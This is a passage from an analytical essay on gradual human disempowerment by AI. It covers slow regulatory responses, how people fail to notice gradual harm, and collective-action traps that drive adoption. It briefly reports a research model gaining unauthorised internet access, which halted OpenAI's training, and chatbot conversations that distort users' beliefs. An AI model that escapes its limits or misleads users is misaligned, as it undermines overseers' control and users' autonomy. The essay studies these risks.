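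The central claim has held up better, since METR's measure has risen from about an hour to 27 hours while the share of working time has risen by only a few percentage points. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review he was not surprised that models fell short on METR's more open-ended tasks. In November 2025, he and Narayanan had published a statement of common ground with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. The two groups agreed that if far more general and capable AI arrived soon and spread widely, it would not behave like a normal technology.

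Firms may adapt to AI faster than factories adapted to electric motors, because AI agents can already do some of the work of fitting AI into a firm, which motors could not do for factories. For example, agents can write the software that connects AI to a firm's records. Firms would still need knowledge that nobody has written down, and errors would be no less harmful.

Even slow diffusion protects societies only if they respond more quickly than AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor think people will mostly stay in control, and that supervising AI will become a growing part of their jobs. They also say governments can and must regulate new high-stakes uses as they appear. How well that works depends on how quickly governments act.

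### How long responses have taken

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal contained no specific rules for general-purpose models, so legislators added them during the negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Bans on a few practices applied from February 2025, and duties for the makers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025.

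The duties for high-risk systems are more directly relevant to gradual disempowerment. They require human oversight of AI that screens job applicants or helps decide who qualifies for public benefits. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them to December 2027, and in some cases to August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready.

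Barring another postponement, the earliest of these duties will therefore apply more than six and a half years after the proposal. If the share of working hours that involve AI doubled every 40 months, the slow end of the range, it would almost quadruple in that time, from 5.3% to about 21%. The 16-month postponement alone is long enough for METR's horizon to grow about 22-fold at its current pace, and for OpenAI's user count to grow 1.7-fold.

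Legislators moved faster on another part of the same amendment, a ban on AI apps that make fake nude images of real people. The ban began to apply on December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, December 2026), only about a year after the Commission proposed the amendment. The victims could identify the harm and its cause, and few people wanted to defend the product.

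Companies can act within days inside their own laboratories. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, August 2026). On September 20, after a research model gained limited internet access, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. It wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

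A quantity that doubles every 3.6 months grows by only about 7% in eleven days. But OpenAI was again switching off its own machines, which is much easier than withdrawing AI from a government that has come to depend on it.

These pauses and the EU's bans changed what companies did or may do, but much of the American response in autumn 2026 consisted of proposals and lawsuits. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. It has not become law, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over alleged harm to users, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). In November, several nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco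 to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). The response lag continues until a company changes its conduct, either because a court or legislature forces it to or because it expects to lose such a case.

### The coronavirus as an early test

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna compared the pandemic with a slow transition to advanced AI and asked whether visible warnings lead institutions to prepare. She used Christiano's definition of slow, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. During a two-year response lag, output would grow by about 41% if it were doubling every four years and would quadruple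 if it were doubling every year.

Krakovna argued that unless institutions improve, a slow AI transition might not be much safer than a fast one. People expect a slow transition to let institutions learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in time that they have a serious problem, but she argued that most institutions wasted these same opportunities in the Covid-19 pandemic. Governments had experience of SARS, an earlier coronavirus, but did not adapt its lessons to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Experts had warned of such an outbreak for years, yet most governments had not stocked up on medical supplies. Western countries had at least another month to prepare while the virus spread in China, and most did little with that time. As late as March 2020, many people still dismissed the virus as no worse than flu.

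One reader objected that most institutions acted within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but might be ample for AI. The formula supports this. If infections double every three days, a two-month delay multiplies them by about a million, while a quantity that doubles every 3.6 months grows by only about half. But the same reader conceded that AI might never produce a crisis that makes governments act so quickly.

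The reader also argued that developers can study failures in weak AI systems and prevent them in stronger ones, whereas nobody can stop new viruses from arising. This argument applies better to faulty AI than to gradual disempowerment, which does not depend on faults. Another reader thought the pandemic resembled a fast transition more than a slow one. Krakovna replied that a transition lasting months is better compared to the response during 2020, and a slower one to the lack of preparation before 2020.

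Her distinction makes governments' record before 2020 the more relevant evidence here, and that record is worse than their response to the emergency. They took weeks to act once the emergency began, but they had had years to take cheap precautions before it. In a later follow-up, Krakovna criticised Britain for delaying a lockdown against the Alpha variant to avoid "cancelling Christmas", but thought that governments had generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus. She took this as a sign that institutions can improve with practice, at least when the new warning resembles an earlier one.

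## Why gradual harm can go unnoticed

The response lag doesn't include any years before the first credible sign of a harm, when the harm may already be growing but people think it is normal. The usual illustration is the story of a frog that stays in slowly heated water until it boils, although real frogs climb out if they can.

People can miss a slow change in at least three ways. In generational amnesia, those who remember the earlier state retire or die. In habituation, one person gets used to a change while living through it. In the normalisation of deviance, an organisation breaks its own rule slightly, comes to no harm, and treats the breach as the new rule. The phrase "creeping normality" covers all three, but they take very different amounts of time.

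### Generational amnesia

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described generational amnesia in a one-page essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995). He wrote that fisheries biologists tend to judge a fish stock against its size at the start of their own careers. By the time the next generation takes over, the stock has shrunk, and they judge later changes against that smaller size. This is a shifting baseline, a standard of comparison that moves because each generation or observer takes the recent past as normal. Pauly later extended the idea beyond fish in *The Solutions Journal*, writing that every generation forms its baseline from the world and society it first sees.

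Gradual harm can go unnoticed even if nobody forgets anything. If a hypothetical fish stock shrank by 2% a year, a biologist would see it decline by 45% over a thirty-year career. After three consecutive careers, 84% of the fish would be gone, but no biologist would have seen a decline of more than 45%.

Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) looked for the effect among 108 fishers of three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where stocks had fallen steeply over sixty years. Old fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as young ones did. Some old fishers had caught 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young ones had on theirs. Few young fishers knew that large fish had once been common. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* describes the same pattern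 in a Brazilian port, where 73% of the older beach-seine fishers said that people had overfished one kind of shark, while beginners thought it was naturally rare.

Some of these differences would appear even without amnesia. An old fisher has had more years in which to have a record day or watch a site decline. Old people may also exaggerate how plentiful things used to be. In *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, Papworth and colleagues (2009) therefore set out three conditions that should count as proof: independent data must show that the environment changed, people's accounts must be consistent with the data, and the accounts must differ with age or experience. In a Yorkshire village, they found generational amnesia about birds, as well as "personal amnesia", in which people who had lived through a change believed that nothing had changed.

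Later studies give a mixed picture. In 2020, *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* reported evidence of the syndrome from large online questionnaires about ten British bird species. The researchers also asked respondents how important it was to conserve the three most threatened species. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), older people judged the declines of the house sparrow and the tree pipit more accurately and were more willing to support conserving them, but this was not true for the cuckoo. These results are some evidence that forgetting past conditions makes people less willing to act.

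People who work with birds seem to be much less affected. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* (2021) reports interviews with 44 professionals and volunteers who monitor or manage birds in England. Experience made no significant difference to how abundant they thought six species were, had once been or ought to be, and the researchers calculated that any effect a larger sample might reveal would be small. Many people in this work use survey data, which may be why their views of the past don't depend on how long they have been doing it.

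Fishers on the island of Sainte-Marie in Madagascar had also noticed the decline of their fishery. In *What can be learned from fishers' perceptions for fishery management planning*, 93% of the men and all of the women said that fish had become scarcer. When asked for the cause, 84% of the men and 59% of the women blamed local fishing.

Generational amnesia is probably too slow to hide gradual disempowerment from society as a whole. If the process takes five or ten years, most adults at the end of it will remember the beginning. Workplaces lose that memory sooner because staff leave. If a fifth of a benefits office's staff leave each year, only a third of those who decided claims before the AI system arrived will still be there after five years, and about a tenth after ten. Their replacements will never have seen the office work without the system.

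### Habituation

Habituation is the tendency to respond less to things that stay constant or change slowly. Someone who walks into a café stops smelling the coffee within about twenty minutes. In *Why People Fail to Notice Horrors Around Them*, Sharot and Sunstein (2024) argue that people get used to corruption and oppression in a similar way. Sharot and Sunstein quote a German who lived under the Nazis and remembered each act of the regime as "only a little worse" than the one before.

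Their experimental evidence is less direct. In Sharot's laboratory, volunteers who could lie for money told bigger lies as the session went on, and the emotional response in their brains weakened with each lie. This shows people getting used to their own dishonesty, not failing to notice what somebody else does to them. Sharot and Sunstein also cite Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which volunteers obeyed orders to give another person electric shocks of gradually rising voltage. They doubt that so many would have obeyed if the strongest shock had come first, which is plausible, but Milgram didn't test it.

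*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) is the largest test of habituation outside the laboratory, using 2.18 billion posts that Americans made on Twitter between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week of the year, the researchers compared the temperature with the average for 1981 to 1990 and counted posts that mentioned the weather. Because some counties had recently had many unusual weeks and others few, they could estimate how quickly people stop commenting on unusual temperatures.

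People stop commenting on unusual temperatures after about five years. This pattern is consistent with people judging the weather against that of the past two to eight years, with most weight on the years two to four years back. To check whether people had stopped commenting because they had adapted, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still worsened it after five to ten years of exposure, so people had stopped commenting on conditions that still bothered them.

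Such a baseline can hide a large change because it is a weighted average of past temperatures. If the temperature rises by *g* degrees every year, the baseline also rises by *g* every year, and the gap between them stays at *g* × *m*, where *m* is the average age of the weather that people remember. If, for illustration, *g* is 0.05°C and *m* is 4 years, people find each year 0.2°C warmer than expected, even after eighty years, when the climate has warmed by 4°C. Moore and colleagues used climate projections for a high-emissions future and found that about a quarter of the years in this century would seem cooler than expected.

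The formula also shows why speed matters. If the benefits office hands an extra 1% of its decisions to AI each year, employees who compare the present with four years ago will find a difference of 4 percentage points. At an extra 10% each year, the difference will be 40 points, which is hard to miss. Fast change therefore partly prevents habituation. But the four-year figure comes from weather, and people experience a given week of the year only once a year. People who use an AI system every day might adjust within months. If they compare the present with three months ago, even the faster handover produces a difference of only 2.5 points.

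Twitter posts are an imperfect measure of what people notice, because people may notice a hot week but think it too ordinary to mention. Moore and colleagues also studied only average temperatures, and they expect storms, floods and fires to be harder to get used to. For gradual disempowerment, the equivalent of a flood might be a scandal in which an AI system wrongly cut off thousands of families. A slow loss of influence without such an event would be more like a change in average temperature.

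Offerman and van der Veen (2015), in *How to subsidize contributions to public goods*, tested whether people respond less to an incentive when it increases gradually. Participants could contribute money to a public good, which benefits everyone in the group whether or not they contribute, and the experimenters raised a subsidy for contributing either quickly or gradually. An intermediate subsidy had a modest effect in both cases. A large subsidy had a strong effect when it was raised quickly but only a modest effect when it was raised gradually, although the final incentive was the same. Participants in the gradual version may have failed to notice the change, or they may have settled into a habit of contributing little and seen no reason to be the first to change.

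A better-known experiment on gradual change now deserves little weight. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, had 76 people approve or reject estimates of the money in pictures of a jar, which always held about $10. They earned more by approving high estimates, but risked a fine if a spot check found the estimate badly wrong. For half of them, the estimate jumped from $10 to $14 in the eleventh round. For the others, it rose by about 40 cents a round to the same level. In the last six rounds, both groups saw identical estimates of about $14. The gradual group approved 52% of them, and the other group approved 24%.

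In February 2025, Bazerman posted a statement on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors explain where their data came from. He wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study that did not confirm the result, and that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims". According to the same page, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four of the paper's studies, and Bazerman never had the raw data. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Caution small ethical lapses lead to a slippery slope* describes another team's finding that people slide from small misdeeds into larger ones by making excuses. Like the lying experiment, that work concerns people's own conduct, so it cannot replace the lost evidence about people who watch others.

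### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and under the original design hot gas was not supposed to damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found such damage. They analysed it, concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety and a second ring as a backup, and accepted the risk. When later flights came back with more damage, they repeated the analysis and accepted more risk.

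Vaughan found that managers at NASA, the American space agency, had mostly followed the safety rules, including the procedures for accepting a known risk, though many people had assumed they knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule. Each decision looked reasonable beside the one before it. On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended waiting for warmer weather, but they could not prove that the cold was dangerous, and their managers overruled them.

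A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Challenger was lost on the shuttle's twenty-fifth flight. If every flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster (an invented figure), the chance of 24 safe flights would have been 0.96²⁴, or about 38%. The shuttle's earlier record was therefore compatible with a risk that nobody would have accepted openly. Vaughan's study is also biased, since she chose the case because it ended in disaster. Engineers accept many small anomalies that are harmless, and a study of one accident can't show how often accepting an anomaly is a mistake.

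This mechanism can take effect in less than the five years of the weather study. Suppose the benefits office requires a caseworker to read every file before the AI system refuses a claim. In a busy week, the caseworkers read only one file in ten. Nobody complains, so the office does the same the following week, and by the end of the year the manager is budgeting for only that much review. The families whose claims the system wrongly refused may not know that anyone should have read their files.

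### Harms that become rarer

People sometimes become more sensitive to a harm as it becomes rarer. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), the psychologist David Levari and colleagues showed participants a thousand dots in shades from purple to blue, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. When the experimenters cut the share of blue dots from half to 6%, participants began to call purple dots blue. In other experiments, participants saw threat in neutral faces once threatening faces became rare, and judged innocuous research proposals unethical once unethical ones became rare.

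This helps explain why a society can solve most of a problem and still feel surrounded by it. It also suggests that people will keep complaining about AI's errors even as developers make them rarer. But Levari and colleagues' main finding is about harms that shrink, whereas gradual disempowerment would grow. If people judge each case against those they have seen recently, a growing harm should make them more lenient, because new losses will look mild beside recent ones. In that case, the experiments are another example of a shifting standard, and they give no reason to expect that people will notice a loss of influence as it spreads.

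Participants' standards drifted even when the experimenters warned them about it or paid them to stay consistent. A warning alone is therefore unlikely to prevent the drift.

### Fixed records and clear displays

A written record does not drift in this way. Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* reports the researchers' conclusion that nothing can replace "long-term independent monitoring" as a baseline. An organisation can protect itself against the normalisation of deviance by writing down its limits before the first breach and letting somebody outside the project enforce them. Sharot and Sunstein put more hope in people. They think that travel, art and contact with people who live differently help people see their own society afresh, and that those who never got used to an injustice can alert the rest.

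The way a record is presented also affects how serious a change seems. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Grace Liu, Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed participants the same warming trend in one of two forms. Some saw a chart of a town's winter temperatures, while others saw a yes-or-no chart of whether the lake had frozen each winter. Across experiments with 799 people, those who saw the yes-or-no chart rated the impact of climate change 0.40 of a standard deviation higher. If the ratings were bell-shaped, about 66% of them gave a rating above the temperature group's average. Follow-up experiments suggested that the yes-or-no chart had this effect because it made people see a sudden break.

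That break is partly an illusion, because the warming was gradual. A yes-or-no record can also reveal warming late, since a lake may freeze every winter through decades of warming before its first ice-free winter. The experiments also measured how serious people thought the problem was, not whether they would act on it.

### A record of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues called for ways to measure human influence, but nobody tracks it the way scientists track temperature. National statistics include a few indirect measures, such as the share of income that goes to wages, though that share was changing long before modern AI.

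A more direct record would state who makes decisions, whether anyone can overrule them, and whether the organisation could manage without the AI system. Each month, the benefits office could record whether a caseworker read every file before a refusal, whether anyone overruled the system, and whether employees decided a batch of claims without it. A "no" to the second question is ambiguous, because nobody needs to overrule a system that makes no mistakes. The third is harder to misread, because it directly tests whether staff can still decide claims themselves. The start date also matters, because the first entry in a record begun in 2030 would describe an office that had already changed.

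The AI company Anthropic has published some partial measures. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used an automated classifier to search 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude, all from one week of December 2025, for those that might lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not their own, or act out of line with their values. Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in about 1 conversation in 1,300, for distorted value judgments in about 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. Milder forms were much more common, appearing in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations.

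Users rated the potentially disempowering conversations higher than others. Ratings fell below average where users appeared to have acted on the chatbot's judgments or instructions, but users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations highly. A company that relied on customer satisfaction to find this harm would therefore miss much of it. The figures come from one product and concern a conversation's possible effect on one person. They don't measure how much influence people collectively have over a government or an economy.

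A second Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), comes closer to measuring delegation. New users of Anthropic's programming agent let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they may have replaced routine approval with closer attention at important moments rather than become habituated. The two groups may also differ because people who distrust the agent probably stop using it.

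### Public concern about AI

In a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, 64% of American adults said that AI is developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026). This is strong evidence that the public has noticed the change, because if gradual change simply escaped notice, most people would presumably think that AI was developing at about the right speed. The result also fits the algebra above, since a fast change leaves a wide gap even between the present and a recent baseline.

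People can worry about AI without keeping track of any particular loss. A poll respondent may think AI is moving too fast because of jobs, fraud, schoolwork or electricity prices. If two towns had similar residents and the same national news, but only one had handed its benefits decisions to an AI system that no employee could overrule, residents of both would probably give pollsters much the same answers. Nobody could tell from the poll which town had lost control of those decisions. To correct the loss, residents would need to know which decisions had moved, when, and who could move them back. General worry may still help them find out, because councillors are more likely to fund a record of these changes when most voters are uneasy about AI.

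## Why a harm that everyone sees can continue

Even if the voters who think AI is developing too fast knew which decisions had passed to machines and wanted them back, they might still do nothing. They could face a collective-action problem, in which each party gains by continuing although all would be better off if all stopped.

*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, argues that people who share an interest do not necessarily act on it. A farmer who would gain from a tariff gets the higher price whether or not he pays dues to the farm lobby, and one farmer's dues will almost certainly not determine whether the tariff passes. A self-interested farmer therefore keeps the money, and if all farmers do the same, there is no lobby. Olson stressed that this holds even when everyone in the group agrees on the goal and on how to reach it.

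Olson allowed for exceptions. Small groups can sometimes cooperate, because each member gets a large share of the benefit and notices what the others do. Large groups need coercion or a separate reward for those who contribute. Unions have made membership a condition of employment, and American farm organisations collect dues out of the rebates that farmers get from their cooperatives. In his dictionary entry *collective action* (2008), Olson observed that the unemployed are not organised anywhere, because they have no workplace to picket and no job to make conditional on membership. People whose work AI had taken over would be in the same position. He also thought that even groups capable of organising usually take some time to do it, so a change that takes only five years may be over before they act.

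### A hundred firms

The problem can get worse as a change proceeds. In an invented example, a hundred firms can each choose to adopt a technology. A firm that adopts it gains 2. A firm that doesn't loses customers to those that do, which costs it 6 times the share of firms that have adopted. Each adoption also costs every firm 0.1, perhaps because dismissed workers have less to spend on what the firms sell.

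If *k* firms have adopted, each adopter has a payoff of 2 − 0.1*k* and each holdout has a payoff of −0.16*k*. The next firm gains 1.9 + 0.06*k* by adopting.

| Firms that have adopted | Each adopter has | Each holdout has | The next firm gains by adopting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 0 | −3.2 | 3.1 |
| 50 | −3 | −8 | 4.9 |
| 99 | −7.9 | −15.84 | 7.84 |
| 100 | −8 | – | – |

Every firm makes the sensible choice, and all of them end up at −8 when they could have stayed at 0. A penalty of 2 for adopting would have stopped the process at the start, but once every firm has adopted, it takes a penalty of nearly 8 to make even one leave.

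The politics are awkward too. Until the twentieth adoption, the adopters are better off than before anyone started, and unless they look ahead they will oppose a ban. From the twenty-first adoption onwards every firm would welcome one, but the penalty needed to make an adopter leave has by then risen to about 3.1. If the government waits until all hundred have adopted, it needs about four times the original penalty. The penalty need not stay that high, because as firms leave, the technology becomes less valuable to those that still use it, and the government can lower the penalty step by step. It can never drop it below 1.9, or the process starts again. (The example also lets firms switch back for free, which is rarely possible.)

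The rise from 1.9 to 7.84 comes entirely from the assumption that holdouts suffer more as their rivals adopt. If holdouts gained instead, because some customers will pay extra to deal with a person, adoption would stop by itself. If the effect on holdouts were the same size but in the opposite direction, the thirty-third firm would lose by adopting.

It also matters who bears the harm. Competition regularly forces firms to do things they would all rather avoid, such as cutting prices, and customers are glad of it. Cartels break up for the same reason that firms fail to agree to stop. If the harm of 0.1 falls on the firms' former employees, or on citizens whose government needs them less, the firms have no shared interest in stopping. The people who do have that interest are then a large, scattered group, the kind Olson expected to stay unorganised.

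### Students who would pay to be rid of TikTok

A firm's spending on a technology doesn't show whether the firm is glad it exists. For social media, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, separated how much people value using it from whether they are glad it exists. In 2023 they ran an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students, whose answers could determine what they were paid.

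The researchers first asked users how much money they would want for leaving a platform for four weeks while everyone else stayed. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. If the other participants at their university were also asked to leave, the averages fell to $39 and $37. The researchers then asked about switching off all participants' accounts, including the respondent's own. On average, users were willing to pay $24 for this on TikTok and $6 on Instagram. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid something.

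The average TikTok user is $24 worse off than if nobody around them used it, and leaving alone would make them another $55 worse off. These figures imply that being the only person off TikTok is about $79 worse than being on a campus without it. The loss from being left out discourages users from leaving alone, as the loss to holdouts discourages firms from opting out in the hundred-firm example.

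When the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, users wanted to keep them, both for themselves and for everyone else. So the students weren't simply expressing a dislike of technology companies or phones. In *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), the same team reports that 76% of Instagram users who wished the platform didn't exist gave fear of missing out as their reason for staying.

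The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey, and 46% for Instagram, agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who agreed may have been unusually tired of the platforms. Which platform is the worse trap also depends on the measure. TikTok is much worse by willingness to pay, but when the researchers asked users whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 33% said yes for TikTok and 57% for Instagram.

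The popularity of an AI product is weak evidence that people value it for itself. OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users may value its products as students value maps, or some may use them because their classmates and colleagues do. Bursztyn and colleagues add that a company in such a market can raise demand by making things worse for people who don't use its product, as X does when it hides full threads from people without an account.

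### Paying together to avoid a disaster

In other experiments, groups can avoid a disaster only by paying together. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If it fell short, everyone risked losing all of that money.

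When the risk of loss was 90%, five of ten groups reached the target. At 50% one group in ten did, and at 10% none did. An equal share of the target was €20 per student. At 90% risk, students kept €20 each for certain if everyone in their group paid that share, but could expect only €4 each if the group paid nothing. Half of the groups still failed at that risk, even though everything was visible to them and reaching the target would have left them with more money on average.

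Groups do much better when they know exactly where the danger begins. In an invented example, ten players must pay 100 in total to prevent a disaster that would cost each of them 50. If nine have paid 10 each, the tenth will pay 10 to avoid losing 50. But if the players know only that the required total is between 50 and 150, with every value equally likely, a further payment of 10 cuts the risk by ten percentage points. That is worth 50 to the group but only 5 to the person who pays, so a selfish player keeps the 10.

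In this example, paying is worthwhile for the individual only if the range of possible thresholds is less than 50 wide. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, derived a similar dividing line and tested it in the laboratory. They predicted that cooperation would succeed when the uncertainty was slightly below the line and fail when it was slightly above, and their results strongly supported the prediction. In comparable games, uncertainty about the threshold for disaster ruined cooperation, but uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did not.

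If the threshold for a disaster is known and the disaster would be bad enough, an agreement to avoid it needs no outside enforcement, because each party wants to contribute as long as the others do. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, "Essentially, nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe." This is the strongest argument for expecting rival states to restrain themselves. It applies poorly to gradual disempowerment, where guesses about the point of no return range from one year to ten and many experts doubt that there is one. In laboratory experiments, people still cooperate more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is no threshold. Research that narrowed the range could therefore help states agree, even if it revealed nothing new about how bad the outcome would be.

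### When users have governed themselves

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades collecting cases in which people solved such problems without a ruler to force them. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, she reported that isolated, anonymous participants in experiments overuse a shared resource, much as the theory predicts. When the experimenters let them talk, they take less and earn more, even though nothing they say is binding.

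Ostrom, Burger and colleagues argue in *Revisiting the Commons* (1999) that the model of the selfish individual works well for ordinary markets but badly for people who can talk, punish each other and make rules. Some people never cooperate, but others will if they are sure they won't be exploited, and a few will cooperate first. Cooperation can grow if a group doesn't start with too many people who never cooperate.

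A striking case is the grassland where Russia, China and Mongolia meet. Mongolia let herders keep their traditional group rules and move between seasonal pastures. Russia and China imposed state farms with permanent settlements, and China later divided the land among households. About three quarters of the Russian pasture had deteriorated, compared with over a third of the Chinese and a tenth of the Mongolian. Three countries are a small sample and they differ in other ways, but the comparison is evidence against the idea that herders left to themselves will always ruin their land.

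In *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003) wrote that such arrangements are easier when people can monitor the resource cheaply, conditions change at a moderate pace, and users meet often enough to trust one another, can keep outsiders out at low cost, and support enforcement of the rules. They noted that few places in the world meet all five conditions.

Delegation to AI meets very few of the conditions that help people limit their use of a shared resource. Nobody counts the decisions that people hand over to AI, so a firm could not tell whether its rivals were keeping a promise to hold back. AI use is also growing fast. Ostrom and colleagues' example of rapid growth is jet skis, whose annual sales in the United States tripled in about ten years and brought conflict with other users of the water. At its recent pace, OpenAI's user count would triple in under three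 years. And any firm with a credit card can start using AI, so an industry that agreed to restrain itself would have trouble keeping out a newcomer that hadn't agreed.

Firms also have a harder time talking to each other than herders do. Competition law often forbids rivals to agree to hold back a product, for the good reason that such agreements usually hurt customers. The companies that build the most advanced models are more like Ostrom's villages, because there are few of them, their researchers know each other, and each can see roughly what the others release. But even if they agreed on how to train models, millions of customers could still delegate whatever the existing models can already do.

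People may also fail to organise in time to stop a harm. According to Ostrom and colleagues, users see little point in organising while a resource is still plentiful, and it is too late once the resource is useless. Successful groups organised between these two points. People at a benefits office that has automated a tenth of its decisions may likewise see little reason to organise.

### What a state can do, and where it stops

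A government can solve the hundred firms' problem most simply, because it can bind all of them at once. No firm needs to trust another, and a firm that obeys loses nothing to its rivals. Olson treated taxes as the model for every other device that makes large groups contribute. Societies routinely stop firms from dumping waste or hiring children to gain a competitive advantage, without having to persuade each factory owner separately.

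Limits work less well when users still have a reason to race each other. In the north Pacific halibut fishery, catch limits protected the fish for decades. But any boat could join, so crews rushed to catch a large share before the others did, which wasted money, endangered the fishers and gave customers worse fish. Ostrom and colleagues conclude that a solution needs both a limit on access and a reason for users not to race. A first-come, first-served cap on the number of decisions an industry may automate would encourage companies to rush in the same way.

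Governments also compete with one another. If the hundred firms are divided equally among ten states, and each state decides for its own ten firms, the first state to permit the technology gains 1 per firm and the last gains 6.4, so the same process repeats among states. Most of the successes that Ostrom and colleagues describe involve groups within a single country. Dietz and colleagues identify the difficulty of punishing violators as a major problem for international agreements, though they count the treaty that protects the ozone layer as a success.

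Whether a state gains by being the first to permit the technology depends heavily on how many states there are. With *n* equal states, the first to permit it gains 2 − 10/*n* per firm, which is positive only if there are more than five states. With just two, the first state's firms each end up at −3 because the state suffers half of all the harm it causes, so it has no reason to start. This is somewhat encouraging for AI, where the United States and China are well ahead of everyone else.

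Mutual restraint between two such states is fragile. If one starts adopting, the other's firms end up at −8 whether or not they adopt, so any additional fear of falling behind will lead its government to adopt too. A government that valued a lead over its rival at 4 per firm would also start, since −3 + 4 is positive. Governments that see AI as a source of military power may care little about economic losses. The calculation also assumes that each government cares about the harm to its own people, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments will care less as they come to need those people less.

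### Whether rivals drive the adoption of AI

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms to replace workers with AI, and also to loosen human oversight of AI as it comes to make better and faster decisions about investment and supplies.

They add two pressures that would make holding out against AI more expensive over time. Employers must pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for people but face few equivalent costs for AI, and regulation may adapt slowly. Firms and workers may also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace. If nobody trains as a caseworker because they expect the job to disappear, an office that wants to keep deciding claims by hand will struggle to hire. The tax difference is easier to correct, since a government could shrink the adopter's initial gain by taxing people and machines more evenly, without banning AI.

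The adoption figures so far fit this argument about incentives only loosely. If firms that held out were already losing badly, they should be adopting AI quickly, but the Federal Reserve economists found in 2026 that most American firms use it lightly or not at all. This is some evidence that the pressure to adopt is still weak, but not strong evidence about the future, since factory owners took decades to reorganise around electric motors. In the hundred-firm example, too, the loss to holdouts is small while few firms have adopted.

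The conduct of AI companies and governments is just as hard to interpret. OpenAI's eleven-day pause in September 2026 suggests that a leading company can hold back when it is alarmed enough, but the pause did little to weaken the company's position, and a year-long pause would be a better test. Some governments may well relax rules because they fear foreign competition. The EU's postponement of its duties for high-risk AI systems doesn't prove that they do, since the Commission gave another plausible reason.

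Growth in the use of AI doesn't show whether competition traps firms into using it either, because a firm that adopts AI to keep up with rivals looks the same in the statistics as one that adopts it to save money. Researchers could tell the two apart with the method that Bursztyn and colleagues used on students, by asking managers how much they would pay to keep AI if their rivals kept it, and then how much they would pay for the whole industry, including their own firm, to keep certain decisions in human hands. A manager who would pay in both cases is trapped and might support a law that bound every firm, while one who would pay only in the first case finds AI useful whatever rivals do and would oppose that law.

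## Why reversal becomes more expensive with time

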